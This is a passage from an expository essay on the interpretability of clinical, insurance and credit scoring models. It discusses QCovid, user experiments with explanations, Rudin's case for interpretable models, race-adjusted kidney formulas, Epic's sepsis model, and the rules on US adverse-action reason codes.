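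Digital Health's *NHS Digital reviewing algorithm after women incorrectly told to shield* (2021) quotes NHS Digital defending the result as appropriate for many of these women, who are more likely than others to develop type 2 diabetes. NHS Digital later let GPs remove women from the shielding list if they had no other significant condition, a BMI between 16 and 41, and a recent blood test that did not show diabetes.

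NHS Digital had to fill gaps in people's records, and it chose to overestimate risk. It gave people with no recorded BMI a value of 31, which counts as obese. If ethnicity or sex was missing, it used the category with the highest risk. Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* reports that about 430,000 patients had at least one default value.

The agency told Pulse that a single default was highly unlikely to put someone on the list by itself. This is plausible, but factors multiply, so a default can still put someone with other risk factors on the list. If a person's true relative risk is 7 and a default multiplies it by 1.5, the result is 10.5 and they qualify.

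A patient who saw only "relative risk 17" could not have known that it came from the wrong diabetes code. The Swindon doctor could not follow most of the mathematics but found the problem by reading the published list of inputs. GPs could also see on a patient's record whether NHS Digital had used a default value. The list of inputs and the note about missing data were more useful than the equation for catching these errors.

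Some users also needed to know how the training data came about. Patients on the original list, such as people with organ transplants, had mostly stayed at home during the first wave. This kept many of them alive, so QCovid underestimates their risk. Hazell and colleagues therefore tell GPs to keep such patients on the list even if the calculator gives an absolute risk below 0.5%. A doctor couldn't detect this distortion from either of QCovid's numbers. The same distortion made asthma look protective in the pneumonia model.

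In a telephone survey of 2,080 people on the list in March 2021, the ONS found that 88% of the newly added people who knew about the advice followed it completely or quite closely, compared with 93% of the earlier group. These figures don't measure whether people were right to rely on the advice. A woman who stayed at home for weeks because of a wrong code would still be counted as following it.

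It is harder to tell whether shielding saved lives. Harries (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Dame Jenny Harries*, recalls objecting in April 2020 that the plan for measuring this was inadequate. The people on the list were so varied, and the virus so new, that nobody could easily estimate how many would have died without the programme.

### Transparent models and odd apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. The model had either two inputs or eight, but both versions gave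 the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from what they were shown.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output, which is good evidence that they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in its predictions (0.25 points on a five-point scale). On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants' final estimates, so both groups would have done better to follow it more closely.

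The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices closer to the American average.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers could then calculate how far each person moved towards it:

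weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000, they have given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weight people gave the prediction did not differ significantly between the two-input model, whose own weights were visible, and the eight-input black box. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its errors, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment for themselves.

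The fourth experiment tested another remedy, warning some of its 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw its weights, but with the warning the difference was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

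These participants were members of the public, not experts, and an experienced nurse might notice an unusual blood test more readily than they noticed a third bathroom. The experiments still suggest two inexpensive changes to hospital software: asking clinicians for their own judgment first, and warning them about unusual cases.

The results don't justify keeping the weights secret. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they could see how much it added for each bathroom. A modeller can use the weights in the same way to check a score before its release, and has more time to do so than someone handling one case after another.

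### Clinicians and biased predictions

Post-hoc explanations might do better, since they concern only the case in front of the user. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the study. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each was meant to see two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

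Without a model, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table gives their accuracy with each model.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations did little to prevent this. Explaining the biased predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no model. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The result may not apply to explanations that list blood pressure or laboratory results, as SHAP's often do, because these may be easier to check against a patient's record than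 an explanation of an image.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. The imaging review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the stages always came in the same order, practice or a second look may account for part of the improvement.

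Testing each condition on a separate group avoids this problem. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without advice or with one of three kinds of language-model output: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. But each group had only 23 to 30 people, so the experiment could easily miss a modest difference between formats.

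The choice of cases matters as much. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges this as a limitation. A clinician could have been right every time by accepting every suggestion without reading the explanation.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a stricter check. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they gave the wrong contribution for each input, and did not tell the doctors. If doctors benefit as much from shuffled explanations as from real ones, the explanations are probably only reassuring them. However, the study's measure of benefit combines the accuracy of the insulin dose with the doctor's confidence. Reporting the two separately would be more informative, because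 a doctor who becomes more confident in the wrong dose is worse off.

An insurer could use past renewals to run a similar test on underwriters, because it already knows what those groups cost after renewal. With Lumiata's test groups, the insurer could have checked whether underwriters overrode the mistaken green lights more often than the correct ones, and whether a list of SHAP values helped them do it.

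## Disputes over interpretability in clinical models

In the experiments on apartment prices and chest X-rays, neither visible weights nor attached explanations reliably helped people catch a model's mistakes. Some researchers still want hospitals to use only models that people can follow. The best-known argument for this is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Cynthia Rudin, who also worked on RiskSLIM. Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions in medicine and criminal justice instead of explaining opaque ones, because errors there do too much harm for anyone to rely on a model they cannot check. Rudin also argues that explanations attached to a black box misrepresent it, and that interpretable models usually predict just as well from structured data, such as tables of test results and diagnoses.

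Rudin's argument is less absolute than the paper's title. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks might need a black box, but reports not having found one. Rudin also defines interpretability broadly, to include neural networks constrained so that people can follow how they reach a prediction.

### Are post-hoc explanations bound to be wrong?

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

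An explanation can also match a model's predictions while misdescribing how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the journalists' model could have used race as a stand-in for those inputs even if COMPAS did not use race.

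This reasoning proves less than Rudin claims, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose software reports that a patient's predicted risk would fall from 30% to 12% if their lactate were normal. An analyst can confirm this by running the model again with a normal lactate value. The statement is exactly true of the model, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model treats other patients. Rudin fairly objects that such statements don't help a doctor decide how far to adjust a score for something the model leaves out, but they can still be accurate.

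*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that the explanations are approximate but argues that they can still help. People often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning, but others still rely on their judgment. The paper cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used a model to help them look for lung lesions on X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software also highlighted the areas that had influenced the model. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

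This is better evidence than a survey of users' trust, but it conflicts with the experiment in which explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Approximate explanations can evidently help in some conditions, and Hatherley and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which ones.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares post-hoc explanations to the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them but still helps people understand how real gases behave. Physicists know that the law fails at high pressures and low temperatures, but doctors seldom have similar guidance on when an explanation method will fail. Holm acknowledges that these methods do not yet meet the standards of validated scientific models.

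The usefulness of an explanation also depends on the kind of data. Rudin shows an image of a dog in which the highlighted areas look almost the same whether the software is explaining the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, agree that highlighting a kidney in an image doesn't show what the model recognised there. They argue that health records are different because a doctor who learns that glucose and BMI drove a prediction knows what those inputs mean. The doctor can then judge whether the inputs are relevant, though not whether the model used them correctly.

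### Do interpretable models predict as well?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, correcting false assumptions about the data and refitting the models. The HACHI model for brain injuries also improved after clinicians read its questions.

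Rudin also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences. On data from one Florida county, the two had similar false positive and false negative rates.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) gives a qualified defence of interpretable models in medicine. Grote notes that Rudin's claim about accuracy is empirical, so a new opaque model could refute it for any particular task. Regressions and decision trees are unlikely to match the best neural networks on medical images. For images, Grote therefore prefers a compromise in which developers build readable parts into a neural network.

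One interpretable network checks mammograms for cancer by comparing a suspicious area with examples that radiologists have marked. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote notes that it is unclear how the network compares with an unconstrained one, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making parts of it readable.

Grote would choose a model that performs consistently across hospitals over one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. This is sensible, but interpretable models can also fail in new places. One version of the HACHI model ranked patients much better at one hospital site than at the other. The heart-disease formulas tested on UK Biobank were easy to inspect but still overestimated risk.

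The measured accuracy gaps between interpretable and black-box models on tabular clinical data range from almost nothing to enough to change which patients trigger an alarm. Rudin's claim is therefore a good reason to try an interpretable model first, but a hospital can't assume that such a model will be as accurate as a black box on the hospital's own task.

Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A regulator would have to decide what counts as equal, and a difference of 0.01 in AUC may matter for one use and not another. The weaker rule, which seems easier to defend, would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. It would not settle how much accuracy hospitals should give up for interpretability, but they would at least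 know the size of the difference.

### Which errors cost more?

During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's proprietary model. Rudin reports that the model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative may be too many.

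Complicated scores also give staff more chances to make mistakes. If a form has 130 entries and staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. This is a good argument against long forms, but it applies less to software that reads test results directly from a patient's record.

High stakes are also a reason to avoid a less accurate model. The philosopher Alex John London made this point in 2019 and called an unsupported general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients improved.

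Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. London concludes that medicine should judge a model by carefully testing whether it works for a specific task.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone responds to it well. Suppose that 200 patients on a ward are getting worse. An opaque model identifies 170 of them and an interpretable one identifies 160. If staff act on 80% of the opaque model's correct warnings and 90% of the interpretable model's, they help 136 patients with the opaque model and 144 with the interpretable one, even though the interpretable model is less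 accurate.

The argument depends on these percentages, which are invented. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they thought was opaque. But in the apartment experiments, people followed a model no more closely when they could see its weights. A hospital would have to measure how its own staff respond. Patients may also have different priorities from doctors. In a study of citizens' juries that the paper cites, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

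### Is validation enough?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that hospitals should not use post-hoc explanations to justify individual predictions. They want developers to show, in as many different populations as possible, that a model improves patients' health and does not disproportionately harm marginalised groups.

In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that explanations can help auditors find bias but may lead doctors to trust a model too much. In her view, doctors would gain more from knowing when the model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population.

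London and Ghassemi both compare opaque models with drugs. Grote objects that a drug's average effect usually carries over to a new hospital better than a model's accuracy does. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Such failures are a strong reason to test models locally but a weaker reason to insist on interpretable ones, since a simple model would also perform poorly on a dark photograph.

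Cinà and colleagues argue that developers do not have to choose between validating a model and explaining it. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, so a developer could first use explanations to discard a model that relies on something medically absurd. The paper also points out that patients can take many drugs without knowing how they work, but only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to recognise when the machines go wrong.

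Holm argues that validation may not be enough when doctors and patients decide together. In an example Holm takes from other philosophers, an opaque model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The patient will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and her doctor needs to tell her more than that the model is usually right.

But an explanation of the model may not answer the patient's question either. A list of the inputs that raised the recommendation's score would explain how the model ranked the options, but she needs to know how long women like her live after each treatment and what the side effects are. That information comes from studies of the treatments, and she would need it even if the model were a three-line formula.

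Several recent papers recommend combining the approaches. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring want hospitals to supplement explanations with information about who designed a model, how they tested it and where it performs poorly. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *Beyond Explainability*, a March 2026 essay by Hackstadt, a computer science student, prioritizes validation, then interpretable models, and reserves post-hoc explanations for audits. If the black box is more accurate, Hackstadt would offer hospitals both the black box and an interpretable model.

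These positions differ on how people are most likely to find a harmful error. Hospitals and transplant services have already faced such errors in widely used scores, including some with formulas that anyone could read.

### The race factor in kidney formulas

Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from the creatinine level in a blood test. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function. A widely used American equation from 2009 used creatinine, age, sex and race. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* describes how researchers developed it with data from 8,254 people whose filtration rate they had measured directly. For Black patients, the equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159.

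*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* describes the factor as an attempt to correct for influences on creatinine other than kidney function. An earlier equation, from 1999, had a similar factor, and anyone who looked up either formula could see its factor.

The race factor in eGFR, which multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159, affected when they could start waiting for a kidney transplant. American patients begin to collect waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20, and those who have waited longer get higher priority. Suppose a Black patient has an eGFR of 22 with the factor and 19 without it (22 ÷ 1.159). A patient of another race with the same age, sex and creatinine would start collecting time immediately, but the Black patient would have to wait until their kidneys got worse.

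Critics objected that race is a social category and that the race factor in the kidney function equation could worsen existing inequalities. In July 2020, two American kidney organisations formed a task force, which worked for ten months. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended a 2021 equation that researchers had refitted without race. Deleting the factor from the old equation would have lowered Black patients' estimates by about 14% and left everyone else's unchanged, whereas refitting changes the other weights too and can affect everyone's estimate.

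A second blood marker, cystatin C, may reduce the need for a race factor. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled tests of equations that use both markers. The average error was −1.8 units for both Black and non-Black participants, but the figure for Black participants was uncertain (95% confidence interval −6.1 to 2.6).

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant rules, banned kidney-function formulas with a race factor in July 2022. The ban did not help people already on the waiting list. In January 2023, a second policy required transplant programmes to find Black candidates who had lost waiting time and correct their records. According to the national transplant registry (SRTR, 2024), a programme has to document that a candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race factor and would have been 20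 or below without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that result.

Old records were often missing. Of the 274 Black patients eligible for a correction at the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 received one and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results. Another 26 had already had a transplant, and nine had died.

HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates nationally had received wait time corrections by June 2025, gaining a median of 1.7 years of credited wait time. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates. This was not a randomized trial, but the comparison between the groups makes it less likely that a general rise in transplants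 explains the increase.

Waiting times were much easier to correct because the race factor was visible in the formula. A transplant programme could take an old blood test, remove the factor and work out when the patient should have started waiting. With a secret or very complex score, it would have needed the old software and all the old inputs. But doctors had been able to see a race factor for two decades before the task force met. Seeing it did not settle whether it belonged in the formula, and no hospital could change the national transplant rules by itself.

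### A sepsis regression that hospitals could not inspect

The Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression, which people can usually follow. But Epic, which supplies the model with its hospital record software, kept the formula proprietary, so the model was as opaque to hospitals as a neural network.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital in a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. The table gives the results at the hospital's alarm threshold.

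| Result | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alarm | 6,971 |
| Sepsis cases with an alarm | 843 |
| Sepsis cases without an alarm | 1,709 |

The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and staff had to respond to about eight alarms for each case it found.

Some of the model's apparent accuracy came from clinicians' own judgment. Hackstadt writes that it relied on signs that they already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff had begun to test for or treat sepsis, in a 2024 study at Michigan, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. A warning that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can raise a model's measured accuracy without helping the patient.

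Hackstadt argues that this circular logic was hidden because the model was a black box. However, the model was simple enough for Epic's developers to read, and an outsider with the formula could have seen whether it gave weight to antibiotic orders. Publishing the formula would therefore have removed most of the opacity without a new model or a post-hoc explanation.

However, the formula alone would not have revealed the model's poor performance at Michigan, where its AUC was 0.63. Wong and colleagues found this by comparing predictions with patient outcomes, which they could do without seeing the weights. This supports Ghassemi's emphasis on validation, but many hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers published such a test.

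Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022 that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Local training may improve accuracy, but it also means a good result at one hospital doesn't show how well another hospital's version works.

### A cost score used to measure need

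In a 2019 *Science* paper, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied a score that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They had data from a large teaching hospital on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically considered patients for its extra-care programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The model did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated this prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

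Cost differs from need because less is spent on people who have trouble getting care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of its calibration would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the score's manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

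Replacing the model with a GLM would not have fixed this. A factor of 3 for expected cost is easy to read, and an interpretable model could show exactly how it arose, but that would not make cost a good measure of illness. SHAP would probably have listed past spending among the main reasons for a high score, which would look sensible to anyone who assumed that sicker people always cost more. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health.

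A score that predicts patients' costs could be suitable for an insurer. If a group of patients will cost less next year because they struggle to see a doctor, an accurate price has to reflect that. A hospital that used the same score to allocate care would give less help to people who already had trouble getting it.

### A published formula for liver transplants

Since 2018, the United Kingdom has used the Transplant Benefit Score to help decide who is offered many of the livers from deceased donors. The score estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant, counting only the next five years:

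benefit = expected years alive with a transplant − expected years alive without one

Both terms can be at most 5. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for an average of 4.8 of the next five years with a transplant and 3.5 without one. A 60-year-old would live for 4.4 with a transplant and 1.4 without. The scores are 1.3 and 3.0, so the older patient comes first. If the younger patient could expect to live for another 35 years after a transplant and the older one for another 15, the formula would ignore the difference. (These figures are invented.)

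The five-year limit may be defensible, because doctors have better evidence about survival over five years than over 35, and because a patient who is likely to die soon has a strong claim to the next liver. But it gives younger people no credit for the decades they could gain, so it is an ethical choice as well as a statistical one.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, published the formula, but some of its effects received wide attention only years later. In 2023, Attia and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the score produced implausible results for patients with liver cancer. In a 2024 modelling study, they found that it tended to rank older patients above younger ones.

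A reader could check every weight in this formula and still not foresee who would get a liver, because each patient's place depends on two survival predictions and on the scores of everyone else on the list. Rudin's preferred kind of model lets outsiders investigate the rankings. Before the scheme allocated its first liver, anyone with the published formula could have scored imaginary patients who differed only in age, or only in whether they had cancer.

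## Disputes over the reasons given for credit and insurance decisions

Anyone can use the published liver formula to score hypothetical patients, but people turned down by a lender or insurer want to know about their own case. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give rejected applicants reasons. Lenders usually do this with reason codes, short standard statements of the main factors behind an adverse decision, such as "too many late payments".

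A reason code is narrower than a description of the model, which would show how many points an applicant loses for each late payment. It also differs from advice, such as to pay off $3,000 of card debt before applying again. A lender can truthfully give an applicant any one of these without the other two.

### What lenders and insurers have to disclose

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's reasons to be specific. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, though the interpretation notes that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If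 the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passed the score but an employee then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also covers insurers. As the Federal Reserve explains, anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit file, must send the person a notice. If a lender used a credit score, it must also list the key factors that lowered the score. But the CFPB does not accept this list in place of the reasons for a refusal, because the lender may have refused the person over something the score leaves out, such as income.

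### One refusal, three main reasons

Suppose a lender's scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 100. An applicant scores 94, and the lender refuses the loan. The table compares the applicant's points with two averages (all the figures are invented).

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 18 | 32 |
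| Late payments | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| Card debt | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 34 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 94 | 101 | 120 |

The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The largest shortfall is then 10 points, for late payments. The other is to compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which makes length of credit history the main reason, with a shortfall of 17 points. The main reason differs because people who barely pass tend to have short credit histories too.

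A SHAP ranking with all applicants as the reference group matches the second method. When a scorecard adds up points, each factor's SHAP value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it. The values are −17 for credit history, −14 for late payments, −5 for card debt and +10 for time in the job. They add up to −26, which is the applicant's score of 94 minus the average score of 120.

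A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. Suppose the applicant owes $8,000 on credit cards, and the scorecard gives 31 points instead of 25 to anyone who owes $5,000 or less. If the applicant had owed $3,000 less, the total would have been exactly 100 and the lender would have approved the loan. Card debt is only third in the SHAP ranking, but it may be the one factor the applicant can change soon.

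All three answers are correct, and anyone with the scorecard could check them by hand. Even with an interpretable model, therefore, a lender still has to choose which reason to put first. A notice with four reasons would probably include all three factors, but if the scorecard had 20 factors, the choice of method could determine whether the notice mentioned card debt.

A lender also has to choose which counterfactual to give, because many different changes could lead to approval. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) points out that to choose well, the lender would have to know how hard each change would be for each applicant, which may be harder to find out than the risk of default. Paying off $3,000, for example, is much easier for an applicant with savings. An applicant who makes the suggested change may still be rejected, because the lender may have raised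 its pass mark in the meantime.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, held a public competition called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Teams received data on applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their homes. They had to predict who would repay satisfactorily and explain both their model as a whole and its individual predictions.

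Cynthia Rudin and colleagues entered an interpretable model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). Their "two-layer additive risk model" combines related inputs into a few partial scores, then combines those into an overall risk. A user can see which partial score raised the risk and which inputs raised that partial score. The model also obeys FICO's monotonicity constraints, which fix the direction of an input's effect. For example, a constraint can prevent the predicted risk from falling when the number of late payments rises.

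The model had an AUC of about 0.80, and Rudin and colleagues write that most machine-learning methods perform almost equally well on this kind of data.

An IBM team entered an even simpler model, with two rules of three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), its accuracy was 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, so IBM's model would make about 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applications. IBM won first place for scoring highest in FICO's evaluation, in which data scientists saw each model's explanations without its predictions and tried to work out what the model would predict.

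*A Holistic Approach*, also from Rudin's group, objects that IBM's model is unlikely to rank applicants well by risk. Its two rules only sort applicants into pass or fail, so a lender that charges riskier borrowers more couldn't use them to set rates. FICO's evaluation may have favoured simple rules because a model with only two possible answers is easier to predict. The evaluation also tested whether experts could follow a model, which doesn't show whether a refused applicant would understand the reasons or benefit from them.

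In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, Rudin and Radin (2019) present the competition as a lesson for other fields. They say its goal was to build a complicated black box and then explain it, but one team found that it didn't need a black box. They ask whether companies also use black boxes they don't need. At a consumer finance conference in 2021, Rudin added that explaining a black box gives it "unnecessary authority".

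The competition supports Rudin's case for trying an interpretable model first, but it used only one dataset of summaries of people's credit files. A lender using millions of raw bank transactions might find a larger accuracy gap, as researchers did for some predictions from long health records.

### Can a complex model give valid reasons?

Lenders can reply that the law requires accurate reasons, not an interpretable model. The CFPB gives two methods for choosing reasons and accepts any other that produces substantially similar results. A lender with a boosted model could replace the applicant's number of late payments with the average for people who barely passed, run the model again and record how much the score improves. Repeating this for each factor would let the lender rank the factors.

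Monotonicity constraints strengthen this reply. If the predicted risk can never fall as debt rises, applicants who are told that debt was a reason won't make their score worse by paying it off. Without constraints, SHAP is a poor guide to the direction of an effect, as Bilodeau and colleagues found for neural networks. But constraints don't show how far debt would have to fall to change the decision, or whether debt should rank above late payments in the list of reasons.

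Changing one factor at a time can also fail completely. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either high debt or three late payments, and an applicant has both. The applicant would still be refused after correcting only one, so the method gives both factors a score of zero, even though they are the only reasons for the refusal. SHAP handles this case better because it would divide the attribution between them.

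Tests of attribution methods suggest that lenders should be careful with reason codes from complex models. Krishna and colleagues showed that these methods often disagree, using datasets that included German loan records. Caraker and colleagues (2026) showed that the methods' rankings of inputs can also change after retraining when inputs overlap.

Credit files contain many overlapping inputs, such as the number of late payments and the months since the last one, so two applicants with the same record could get different reasons a month apart. A lender can reduce this by giving both inputs the same reason code, "recent late payments". It would still have to test whether the main reasons change when it retrains the model.

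### The withdrawn American circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) rejected the use of the checklist in its own sample forms when the listed reasons are inaccurate. For example, if a model refused someone because of their occupation, a lender that ticked "insufficient income" would be giving a false reason.

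The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* describes the agency's view that even lawful guidance should return only if it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens.

The withdrawal probably changed lenders' legal duties very little, because the circulars explained a regulation that remains in force. The official interpretation still requires lenders to give the actual reasons and makes no exception for complex models. The CFPB published a major revision of Regulation B in April 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, lists three main changes, which concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the reasons for refusals. However, applicants have lost a clear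 official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons, which may matter if a lender argues that it does.

### True reasons that don't help

Critics of reason codes point out that a true reason can be useless to the person who receives it. In the CFPB's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason for the decision, even when its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. The lender doesn't have to explain the connection, so the applicant may not know whether the car was too old or too new. "Length of credit history" is clearer, but the applicant can only improve it by waiting.

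When Congress strengthened the law in 1976, it expected specific reasons to be useful. The legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, describes people learning that they had moved or changed jobs too recently, or already had too much debt. Each of these reasons suggests when or how to apply again.

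A reason can help someone find a mistake even if it is useless as advice. An applicant who receives "age of automobile" can check whether the lender has the right car on file. In the QCovid case, a doctor found the wrong diabetes code only because the list of inputs was public. From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will give people a right to correct inaccurate data used in some automated decisions, but not the prediction or score itself.

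### The €10 phone contract

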